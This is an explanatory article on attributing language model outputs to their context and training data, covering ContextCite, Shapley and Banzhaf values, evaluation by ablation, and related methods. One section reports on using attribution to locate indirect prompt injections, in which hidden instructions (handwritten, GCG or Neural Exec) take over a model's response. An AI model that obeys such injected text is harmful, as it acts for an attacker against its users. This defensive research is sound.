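# Attributing a Language Model's Output to Its Context and Training Data: ContextCite, Influence Functions and Data Shapley

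## What attribution to context and to training data measures

Attribution, for a language model, means tracing an output back to the text that produced it, which comes from the context and the training data. The context is the material in the prompt that a user or a program supplies along with a question, such as articles, search results or notes. The training data is the much larger body of text from which the model learned. Context attribution scores parts of the context by their effect on a statement the model generated. Training data attribution scores training examples by their effect on what the trained model outputs. The related task of data valuation scores training examples by how much they improve the model's performance in general. A source is any unit that receives a score, such as a sentence, a document or a training example.

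Someone checking a summary can use attribution to look for the sentence behind a doubtful claim, and a developer can use it to look for the training examples that made a model misbehave. The methods work differently, but most try to predict the result of an ablation, an experiment that removes some of the sources and measures the output again.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response R, given a context C and a question Q, is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens r₁, r₂ and so on:

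p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes tiny, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The same calculation works for part of a response. To attribute one sentence, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of that sentence given the context, the question and the response up to that point.

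These probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters (often called its weights), which are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training sets the parameters by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.01 if it was 0.99. The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives, one for each parameter, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter grows. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

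*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines the trained parameters as those that minimise the sum of the losses over all training examples. Removing an example deletes one term from that sum, which changes the minimising parameters and therefore every probability the model computes.

### One notation for both problems

Given n sources, let w be a list of n numbers, where wᵢ = 1 if source i is present and wᵢ = 0 if it is removed. Let f(w) be the measured output when only the sources marked 1 in w are present. Attribution is the problem of describing how f depends on w.

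For context, f(w) is the probability of the original response when the prompt contains only the sources that w keeps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens of the other sources, but note that a placeholder would also work. For training data, f(w) is the output of a model trained on the examples that w keeps. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split this second f into two steps. A learning algorithm turns w into a trained model, and a measurement function turns that model into a single number, such as its loss on one test example. They also let wᵢ take values other than 0 and 1. Because wᵢ multiplies the loss of example i during training, an example can count for half, or for one percent more than usual.

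Computing one value of f takes one inference pass in the context case, meaning a single run of the finished model over the prompt and the response, but one retraining in the training case. Removing each source in turn from a context of 98 sentences takes 98 passes, which is feasible but wasteful, whereas doing the same for a million training examples means training a million models. Context methods can therefore run real ablations and try to reduce the number they need. Methods for training data mostly estimate the result of retraining instead, very often from derivatives, which the continuous version of w makes available. According to Park and colleagues, fitting scores directly to the outputs of retrained models takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

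The second difference is noise. For context, f(w) is a definite number once the model and response are fixed. But retraining on the same data gives a different model each time, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. This variation can be larger than the effects attribution tries to measure. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) valued 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the random seed. For the two most common kinds of score, both defined below, the rankings from different runs were almost uncorrelated, with average correlations of about 0.001 and 0.038. One remedy is to define f as the average over many training runs, so that attribution describes the learning algorithm rather than a particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom prefer to fix the seed and the order of the data, which makes f(w) exact. The scores then describe how one specific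 model would have turned out with different training data.

Holding the response fixed also matters, because deleting a source, generating a new answer and comparing the two texts would measure something different. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a score has no meaning until its user has stated which output it explains, what stays fixed and which sources may receive credit. The choice of sources is easy to get wrong because each generated token becomes an input for later tokens. Nguyen applied a gradient-based method to the open model OLMoE on 120 factual questions and found that the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution for the next token, while the question received 25%. Treating these figures as a measure of the prompt's influence would badly underestimate it, because the prompt also shaped the earlier tokens.

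### Cause, support and value

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named two kinds of attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support the truth of a statement, which is what "source" ordinarily means. Contributive attribution finds sources that caused the model to make the statement, and the methods here mostly look for these. They used "contributive" only for training sources, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to the context.

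Corroborative and contributive attribution can give different results when a model misreads a passage. Suppose an article in the prompt reports that a museum closed for repairs in 1998 and reopened in 2003, and the model, asked when the museum was founded, answers 1998. A corroborative method finds no source, because no text in the prompt supports that answer. A contributive method gives the sentence about the repairs a high score, because deleting it would make "1998" far less probable. A reader can then check that sentence and see the mistake. The results also differ if the model would have answered correctly from its training alone, since a passage that states the answer then corroborates it but contributes almost nothing.

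Corroboration depends only on the statement and the source text, so the same documents would support a sentence whichever model wrote it. Contribution always involves a comparison with what this model would have done without the source. There is less agreement on what counts as a change in that comparison. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If a model trained without some source would say "at least 3,000 kilometres", they count the source as contributing to the meaning of the answer. If it would say "3,475,000 metres", they do not, because the claim is the same. Measures based on probability or loss don't separate changes in meaning from changes in wording, so a source can score highly when it affects only the wording. Nearly all existing methods still use probability or loss because these are easy to compute and vary smoothly.

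Data valuation uses the same framework, but f(w) is a performance score, such as accuracy on a test set, instead of the probability of one response. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, describe the link between attribution and valuation with a table that has a row for each training example and a column for each test example. Each cell contains the training example's attribution score for that test example, and the average of a row is the training example's value. Opposite effects cancel in the average, so a training example that raises one output by 0.2 and lowers another by 0.2 has a value of zero, although it matters to both.

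The value of a data point also depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) gives the example of 1,000 patients whose records train a model to predict heart disease. Some patients' records may be more valuable for predicting the age at which the disease begins than for predicting whether it occurs.

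### Leave-one-out, Shapley and three identical passages

How should f turn into one score per source? The most direct choice is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the output when source i goes and all the others stay:

LOOᵢ = f(all sources) − f(all sources except i)

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, considers smaller sets too. Start with no sources and add them one at a time in some order. When source i joins, record how much f rises; this is its marginal contribution to the sources already there. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders, and it is the only score that satisfies a short list of fairness axioms. As a formula, with S standing for any set of sources that excludes i, and |S| for the number of sources in it:

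Shapleyᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The fraction weights each set S by the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Wang and Jia instead favour the Banzhaf value, which gives every set S the same weight.

The three scores can differ completely. Suppose a context has three identical passages, A, B and C, each enough on its own for the answer, and f is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if none is. The table lists every set of other passages to which A could be added, A's marginal contribution to that set, and the weight of that case in each score.

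| Passages already present | Marginal contribution of A | Leave-one-out weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Score of A | | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A makes a difference only when it is added first. This happens in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and in one of the four equally likely sets, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. Leave-one-out tests only the bottom case, where B and C already supply the answer, so A scores 0. By symmetry, B and C get the same scores.

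*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three scores can be read from one curve. The curve gives the expected marginal contribution of source i when each of the other sources is kept with probability t. For the three passages, it is (1 − t)², the chance that both of the others are missing. The leave-one-out score is the curve's height at t = 1, which is 0. The Banzhaf value is its height at t = 1/2, which is 1/4. The Shapley value is the area under the curve from 0 to 1, which is 1/3.

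The gap widens with more copies. Brajovic and colleagues prove that when any one of n interchangeable examples is enough to secure a benefit u, each example has a leave-one-out effect of 0 (for n of two or more), a Shapley value of u/n and a Banzhaf value of u/2ⁿ⁻¹. If any one of ten copies of a passage secures a benefit of 1, each copy would get 0, 1/10 and 1/512, respectively.

These numbers are all correct. Deleting any one of the three passages changes nothing, as leave-one-out predicts. But adding up the three leave-one-out effects predicts that deleting all three also changes nothing, when the answer actually disappears. The Shapley values add up to 1, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting all three, but they also imply that deleting a single passage has an effect of 1/3, when it has none. No set of fixed scores, one per passage, can predict the effect of every deletion by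 addition, because each passage's effect depends on which others are present.

### Testing scores against real removals

Faithfulness is the degree to which scores predict the real effect of removing sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure it in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop deletes the k highest-scoring sources and records how far the log-probability of the original response falls:

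top-k drop = log f(all sources) − log f(all sources except the top k)

Suppose a response has probability 0.36. If deleting the two sources that one method ranks highest lowers the probability to 0.02, the drop is log(0.36/0.02), or about 2.9. If deleting another method's top two lowers it only to 0.20, the drop is about 0.6, so the first method has found the more important pair. No method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, because leave-one-out tries every single deletion. But the measure evaluates only the top of the ranking. It can also fail to distinguish between methods when sources repeat each other. With the three identical passages, every method has a drop of zero at k = 1 and k = 2.

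The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole list of attribution scores. Park and colleagues introduced it for training data because inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and exact leave-one-out effects or Shapley values take too much computation to use as a reference for large models. They draw random subsets of the training set, all of one size, and retrain a model on each. The predicted output for each subset is the sum of its examples' scores, because most attribution methods already treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' importances. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, so it is 1 when their order is identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when their order is reversed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute the LDS for context using random ablations of the prompt.

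In an invented example, four passages have the scores A = 0.5, B = 0.3, C = 0.1 and D = 0, and five ablations give the following results.

| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual f | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | 0.62 | 3 |
| B, C, D | 0.4 | 3 | 0.70 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| C, D | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |

With m ablations and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1)). Two ranks are each off by one, so the sum is 2, and the LDS is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

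With five ablations, the result can change only in steps of 0.1, and it is biased. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) apply a correction based on the share of pairs in the right order. In the table, nine pairs out of ten are in order, and the corrected figure is 1.0 even though the ranking is not perfect. The correction is right on average over many queries (the outputs whose causes are sought) but unreliable for a single query. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, averaged results from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as those from 96 without it. Park and colleagues had suggested 100 to 500 retrained models for an ordinary estimate.

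Training noise also lowers the LDS. According to Vary and colleagues, the measured value of an ordinary correlation equals the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of data, and R is the number of retrainings per subset. The median λ for their CIFAR-10 classifier was 3.43, so a perfect method would reach about 0.77 with the usual five seeds per subset and 0.48 with one. For GPT-2 on the WikiText-2 text collection, λ was 0.39 and the maximum with five seeds is about 0.96. A method that scores 0.5 on one task may therefore be better than one that scores 0.6 on another.

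Even a perfectly estimated LDS doesn't measure the size of effects. Multiplying every score in the table by 100 would leave the LDS at 0.9, even though it would produce impossible predictions, such as a probability of 80. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted losses against true ones, they had to rescale the predictions of the older methods, but those of their own method, MAGIC, were already on the right scale. MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B measures only how well it orders the effects, so the evidence that it also gets their size right comes from the plot. Anyone who wants to know how much an output would change, and not only which removal would change it more, needs a measure of absolute error.

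Summing scores can also give wrong predictions, even when the scores are exact. Heidari and colleagues construct a case with four groups of training data in which a model succeeds only if it has group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Every group has a Shapley value of exactly 1/4, so the predicted output for every pair of groups is 1/2, but four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS on pairs is undefined because the predictions are constant. In their retraining experiments with eight groups, a fitted model that allowed for interactions ranked unseen subsets with a correlation of 0.74. Reducing the same fitted model to one Shapley value per group and summing these values lowered the correlation to 0.39.

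Finally, the LDS tests only random removals. People who act on attribution scores usually remove the top-ranked examples, everything from one publisher, or every copy of a text. A random ablation that keeps each passage with probability one half drops all three of the identical passages one time in eight, so a test on context will include that case fairly often. The MAGIC experiments removed a random 1% of the training data, which removes all three of a given set of duplicates in only about one subset in a million. A method that scores every copy at zero loses almost nothing on such a test, though it misses the entire effect of deleting all three.

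## ContextCite: fitting a linear model to context ablations

A context of 98 sentences allows 2⁹⁸ different ablations, roughly 3 × 10²⁹, which is too many to measure the output under each one. ContextCite measures it under a few dozen random ablations and uses the results to fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that stands in for the language model and predicts the output under the rest. The surrogate is linear. It starts with a constant and, for each sentence that is present, adds a fixed number, which is that sentence's attribution score.

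### From ablations to scores

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, starts with a context, a question and a response the model has already generated. The user picks a statement in the response, and the method then takes five steps.

1. Split the context into n sources, normally sentences.
2. Draw m random ablations, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2 independently of the others.
3. For each ablation v, run the model on the shortened context and record f(v), the probability of the original statement.
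4. Convert each probability to a logit, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], which is the logarithm of the odds.
5. Fit g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ with LASSO, a form of linear regression that favours weights of exactly zero, and return the weights w as scores.

Suppose a context has three sentences and the logit of the model's answer is −4 + 5a + 3b + 0c, where a, b and c equal 1 for a sentence that is present and 0 for one that is missing. A logit x corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives these values:

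| Sentences kept | Logit | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 0.98 |
| a, b | 4 | 0.98 |
| a, c | 1 | 0.73 |
| a | 1 | 0.73 |
| b, c | −1 | 0.27 |
| b | −1 | 0.27 |
| c | −4 | 0.02 |
| none | −4 | 0.02 |

Someone who sees only probabilities can recover the formula from four suitable draws. Suppose the draws are {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {b}, and their probabilities convert to logits of 4, 1, −1 and −1. Adding c to {b} leaves the logit at −1, so c has weight 0. Adding a to {b} raises the logit from −1 to 4, so a has weight 5. The logit for {a, c} is 1, and the weights of a and c add up to 5, so the constant is −4. The logit for {b} is −1, which is 3 more than the constant, so b has weight 3. A real model's logits never fit a formula this neatly, so ContextCite uses regression instead of solving equations.

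The linear model predicts the logit because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The probabilities in the table also happen to be additive, because its logits are symmetrical around zero. If the constant were −1 instead, the model would be fairly likely to give the answer with no context. Removing a would then lower the probability by 0.12 when b is present (from 0.999 to 0.88) and by 0.71 when b is absent (from 0.98 to 0.27), although it would lower the logit by 5 in both cases.

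For a long statement, the logit is close to the log-probability, because f is tiny and 1 − f is close to 1. This also explains why scores differ so much between statements. When Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, described the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence article, the two highest scores were 58.1 and 33.9, for sentences about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula and at McMurdo Station. The third-highest was 3.06. In a short answer naming the musician Steven Wilson, the top score was only 1.82, which still multiplies the odds of the answer by about six. Scores can rank the sources of one statement, but comparing them across statements of different lengths makes little sense.

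### What the weights estimate

Without the LASSO penalty, step 5 would be ordinary least squares, and each weight would have a simple meaning. Because every sentence is present in half of the ablations, independently of the rest, the weight of source i tends towards

wᵢ = (average of g when i is present) − (average of g when i is absent)

as the number of ablations grows. In the table, the average logit is 2.5 over the four rows with a and −2.5 over the four without, and the difference is 5. Every combination of the other sentences is equally common on both sides, so their effects cancel. What remains is the Banzhaf value of source i, calculated on logits.

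A random ablation of a 98-sentence context keeps 49 sentences on average, and almost always between 34 and 64. A sentence's score describes what it adds to contexts like these, not the effect of removing it from the full context. The two are the same if effects are additive, because a sentence then adds the same amount to any context.

LIME and Kernel SHAP, two older methods for explaining classifiers, fit surrogates similar to ContextCite's but weight the ablations differently. LIME gives more weight to ablations close to the original input. Kernel SHAP gives more weight to subsets that are nearly full or nearly empty, so that the regression returns Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME with equal weights, extended to generated text. In their comparison on five datasets, removing the sources ContextCite identified lowered the response's probability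 more than removing those Kernel SHAP identified, especially when there were few ablations.

The penalty changes the weights slightly. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, write the quantity that LASSO minimises as

(1/m) × sum over ablations of [g(v) − w·v − b]² + λ × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all subsets are equally represented, the solution moves each average effect towards zero by 2λ and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. With λ = 0.5, the weights 5, 3 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0. The scores are therefore a little too small, in exchange for a large saving in computation.

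### Why 32 ablations can be enough

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations to fit the surrogate for the Antarctic article, which has 99 unknowns (a weight for each sentence and the constant). LASSO can fit this many unknowns from so few ablations, provided that only a few sentences matter. Ordinary least squares can't, because infinitely many sets of weights match 32 measurements perfectly.

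Across 32 ablations, each sentence has its own random pattern of presence and absence, and the chance that two given sentences share a pattern is one in 2³², or about one in four billion. If a single sentence drives the answer, the logit rises and falls with that sentence's pattern, and no other sentence fits nearly as well. If several sentences matter, their effects overlap, and identifying them takes more ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a result from high-dimensional statistics that the required number of ablations grows in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of sources that matter and n is the total number of sources. Doubling k doubles the requirement, but going from 98 sentences to 196 raises it by only about 15%. The result leaves out the constant of proportionality, so it can't show by itself that 32 ablations are enough.

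Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted how many changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. In 95% of cases, the number was 11 or fewer for summaries of news articles (the CNN DailyMail dataset) and 6 or fewer for answers to search queries from Wikipedia articles (Natural Questions), although some of these articles had hundreds of sentences. Leave-one-out tests like this one miss facts that the context states twice, so the number of sentences that matter may be higher. LASSO also predicted the effects of new ablations better than ordinary least squares did with the same number of measurements.

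### How well the scores predict ablations

In the main evaluation, published in 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The models answered questions about a whole Wikipedia article in TyDi QA, answered questions by combining facts from several short documents in HotpotQA, and wrote summaries of up to three sentences in CNN DailyMail. The researchers scored each sentence of a response separately, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations.

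ContextCite had four main competitors:

- leave-one-out;
- average attention, which adds up the weights that the model's attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) place on a sentence while generating the statement;
- the gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the statement's probability is to small changes in the numerical representation of a sentence;
- embedding similarity, which compares the meaning of a sentence with that of the statement and ignores the model that wrote it.

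With only 32 ablations, ContextCite generally matched or beat all four on the top-k drop (for k = 1, 3 and 5) and on the LDS. Leave-one-out, by comparison, needs about 166 passes for an average TyDi QA article. More ablations improved ContextCite further. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a user would need to test it on their own model before relying on it. The pattern was the same on two more question-answering datasets and on Mistral-7B. ContextCite also did better in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, the largest model in the study, where it was compared only with attention and similarity.

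Individual examples vary a good deal around these averages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted predicted against actual logits for 16 random examples from each of three datasets, using 256 ablations. The table gives the context sizes and the Spearman correlations printed on those plots.

| Dataset | Average sentences per context | Largest context | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
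| CNN DailyMail | 32 | 172 | 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.99 |
| TyDi QA | 166 | 872 | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 103 | 353 | 0.81 | 0.37 to 0.96 |

A linear surrogate is thus very accurate for most news summaries and occasionally poor for question answering. The lowest correlation, 0.37, came from a statement whose logit stayed between about −3 and 0 whichever parts of the context were removed, so there was little variation to predict. Low variation doesn't explain the second lowest correlation, 0.47, where the logit ranged from about −100 to −65.

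Smaller sources make the task harder. ContextCite still matched or beat its competitors when the sources were single words in a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic, but its LDS was lower. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons: a statement may depend on many words at once, which weakens the sparsity assumption, and words depend on each other more than sentences do, which weakens the additivity assumption.

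### Checking statements, pruning the context and finding injected instructions

If the sentences that caused a statement don't support it, the statement may be wrong. To test this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and found the top k sources of each answer. They then showed the model only those sources and asked whether the answer followed from them. They used the probability of "yes" as a verification score and measured its AUC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

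Showing only the top source raised the AUC by 5.0% on HotpotQA, and showing the top eight raised it by 4.8% on Natural Questions, compared with showing the whole context. The gain shrank as more sources were included, and with 128 sources on Natural Questions the AUC fell by 0.4%. Even with the gains, the AUC was only about 0.65 on HotpotQA and somewhat above 0.7 on Natural Questions. The score might help decide which answers to check first, but it is far too weak to replace checking.

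The second application deletes everything except the top k sources and generates the answer again. On HotpotQA the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the generated and the correct answer, rose by 3.1% with four sources. It fell by 1.3% with one source and didn't change with sixteen. On Natural Questions the best gain was 1.3%, with 32 sources. (For HotpotQA, in both applications, the model received the whole short document around each selected sentence.)

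Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Pruning can help when the model relied on the right passage but misread it among distracting material. If the model relied on the wrong passage, the error remains, because pruning keeps the sources behind the original answer. The gains suggest that the model does sometimes misread the right passage, but these gains are modest for a procedure that used 256 extra passes per answer.

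The strongest results concern indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document so that a model reading it will obey them. An injected sentence that takes over the response should have a very high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it ranked first more than 95% of the time, but the rate differed between the three attacks they tried:

| Attack | Model | Successful attacks tested | Injected text ranked first |
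|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by hand | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% |
| GCG, an automated search for text that triggers a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% |
| Neural Exec, optimised text wrapped around an instruction | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% |

Pooling the attacks does give a little over 95%, mostly because Neural Exec supplies two thirds of the cases. ContextCite always ranked the handwritten instructions in its top three. It tended not to rank an attack first when the attack had only a slight effect, as when an injected sentence made Phi-3-mini add a wrong detail to an otherwise normal description of a pool player. In another miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. That attribution was arguably correct, because the model refused even without the injected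 text.

All of these tests used documents that contained a successful attack. ContextCite would also rank some sentence first in a harmless document, so the figures don't give a false alarm rate. An investigator can use ContextCite to decide where to look after a suspicious response, but these experiments don't show that it can detect attacks automatically.

### Where the linear model can fail

Additivity fails when sentences are useful only in combination. Suppose a question needs facts from two sentences, a and b, and the logit is 4 if both are present and −4 otherwise. The best linear fit over all four subsets is −6 + 4a + 4b. It predicts that deleting a from the full context lowers the logit by 4, but the true drop is 8. With one sentence missing, it predicts a probability of 0.12 for the answer, but the true probability is 0.02. The ranking is still sensible, and the fit explains two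 thirds of the variance.

Combinations do matter in practice. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "never fails to impress" in a film review. Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the two words together. SPEX adds terms for groups of sources to the surrogate, and on long inputs it reconstructed model outputs up to 20% better than methods with one score per source. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), needs less computation. It fits decision trees to the ablations and extracts the important groups from the trees. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, the accuracy of a LASSO surrogate levelled off as the number of ablations grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This indicates that the LASSO's remaining error came from its linear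 form, not a shortage of data.

This is good evidence against strict additivity, but it doesn't make ContextCite a bad choice. Butler and colleagues replaced missing sentences with a mask and measured perplexity, a per-token version of the response's probability, so the gap may be a different size for ContextCite's logits. Their experiments also used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n ablations, which for 98 sentences is roughly 1,300 to 5,200 passes, compared with ContextCite's 32. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a few ablations out of the fit and checking the predictions against them to see whether the linear model works for a given statement.

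The ablated texts may be unnatural inputs, and that check can't detect this. Deleting about half the sentences of an article breaks many links between the rest. If one sentence introduces Charlie and the next begins with "he", deleting the first can make "he" refer to a man mentioned earlier. The second sentence is then false, and the measured effect of the deletion combines the loss of one fact with the addition of a false one. Held-out ablations have the same defect as the ones used for fitting, so a surrogate could predict them perfectly and still misdescribe the model's behaviour on intact text. Using paragraphs or documents as sources would reduce the problem but make the scores less precise.

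Nguyen's point that a prompt also acts through the model's own earlier tokens applies here too. Suppose a response gives a person's year of birth from the context and then the person's age. The model can work out the age from the year it has just written, so the age may appear to have no source in the context.

ContextCite also needs the probability of a fixed piece of text under each altered prompt. Anyone who runs an open model can compute this, but a service that returns only generated text doesn't supply it. Kang and colleagues mention one substitute, comparing texts by the similarity of their embeddings. This would require generating a new answer for every ablation, which adds sampling noise. Computing the probabilities with a different, open model would avoid the noise, but the scores would describe that model's use of the context.

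### Learning from ablations: AT2 and SelfCite

ContextCite starts afresh with every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a rule that works across examples. Their method, AT2, rests on the observation that some attention heads track the material a model uses and others don't, which may be why a plain average over heads is unreliable. AT2 gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source as

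scoreᵢ = sum over heads of θ(head) × attention from the statement to source i

AT2 chooses the coefficients so that the summed scores predict the results of real ablations. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 passes. ContextCite would need the same number of passes to attribute 2,000 responses at its smallest setting of 32 ablations. Once trained, AT2 scores a new response in less than half the time of a single pass. It performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example with many ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. It worked nearly as well when the training examples came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task itself. AT2 still adds up one score per source, so, like ContextCite, it assumes that the sources' effects are additive.

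AT2 also changes the ablation by blocking the model's attention to a sentence's tokens instead of deleting them. The other tokens keep their positions, but a pronoun that refers to something in the blocked sentence still loses its referent. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using the attention that an image region receives while a model writes out its reasoning to predict the effect of removing that region.

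SelfCite uses ablation to train a model that writes its own citations. For a statement r, a context C and a set E of cited sentences, the reward is

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context is not. Because the cited sentences are removed or kept as a set, the reward doesn't assume that their effects add up. In the three-sentence example, citing a alone gives a reward of log(0.73/0.27) = 1, and citing a and b gives log(0.98/0.02), or about 4. Citing all three also gives about 4, so the reward doesn't penalize a useless extra citation. Chuang and colleagues therefore limited the length of citations when choosing among candidates, and in training they padded or trimmed the rejected examples to match the length of the preferred ones. Without this length matching, the model learned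 to cite more text instead of better text, and its citation F1 on HotpotQA was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

The experiments started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on 45,000 examples with citations. Its average citation F1 on the LongBench-Cite benchmark was 73.8. Generating ten candidate citations per statement and keeping the one with the highest reward raised this to 77.5. Training the model on 2,000 documents to prefer high-reward citations gave 77.9 without the extra candidates, and combining both methods gave 79.1. ContextCite, applied to an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and using a threshold to convert its scores to citations, reached 64.3 with 32 ablations and 68.9 with 256.

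SelfCite produces better citations in this comparison, but the results are little evidence about faithfulness. In the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports the statement, which is corroborative attribution, whereas ContextCite tries to identify which parts of the context caused the model to generate it. The underlying models also differed, and LongCite-8B already scored higher than ContextCite before SelfCite was applied.

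Chuang and colleagues also tried to replace the 45,000 examples with about 11,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B that they labeled using ContextCite. A model trained on these labels scored 65.7, and SelfCite's training and selection raised its score to 71.5, close to LongCite-8B. But answer correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6 after training on the ContextCite labels. Chuang and colleagues think this was probably because they left ordinary instruction data out of the training mix.

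## Estimating the effect of removing each passage in a long context

Exact leave-one-out scores for a context of 2,000 passages take 2,001 inference passes. Every pass covers nearly the whole context, so doubling the number of passages roughly quadruples the compute. ContextCite uses only a few dozen passes, but its scores measure what a sentence adds to contexts with about half the sentences removed. Measuring the effect of removing one passage from the full context requires leave-one-out scores or an estimate of them that takes less compute.

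### AttriBoT: cached computation, large blocks and a smaller model

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines three techniques for speeding up leave-one-out scoring. The first reuses earlier computation. At each attention layer, a language model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. Deleting passage 500 leaves the keys and values of passages 1 to 499 unchanged, so a program can store them and resume at passage 501. This should save about half the work. The measured speed-up was 1.6 times, and the scores stayed the same apart from rounding errors.

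The second technique scores large blocks before small ones. Suppose a context has 1,000 sentences in 100 paragraphs. Deleting each paragraph in turn takes 100 passes. If the program then keeps only the three highest-scoring paragraphs, scoring their 30 sentences takes 30 more passes over a very short text. The total is about a tenth of the work of deleting each of the 1,000 sentences in turn. The technique relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

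The third technique uses a small proxy model from the same family. The proxy only has to assign the large model's answer a probability that responds to deletions much as the large model's does, so it need not be able to write that answer itself. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter version reached 0.88 with roughly a seventieth of the compute. Proxies from other model families did somewhat worse. A proxy can also select sentences for the large model to rescore. The 8B model's top ten sentences included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the 70B model, which could then rescore just those ten.

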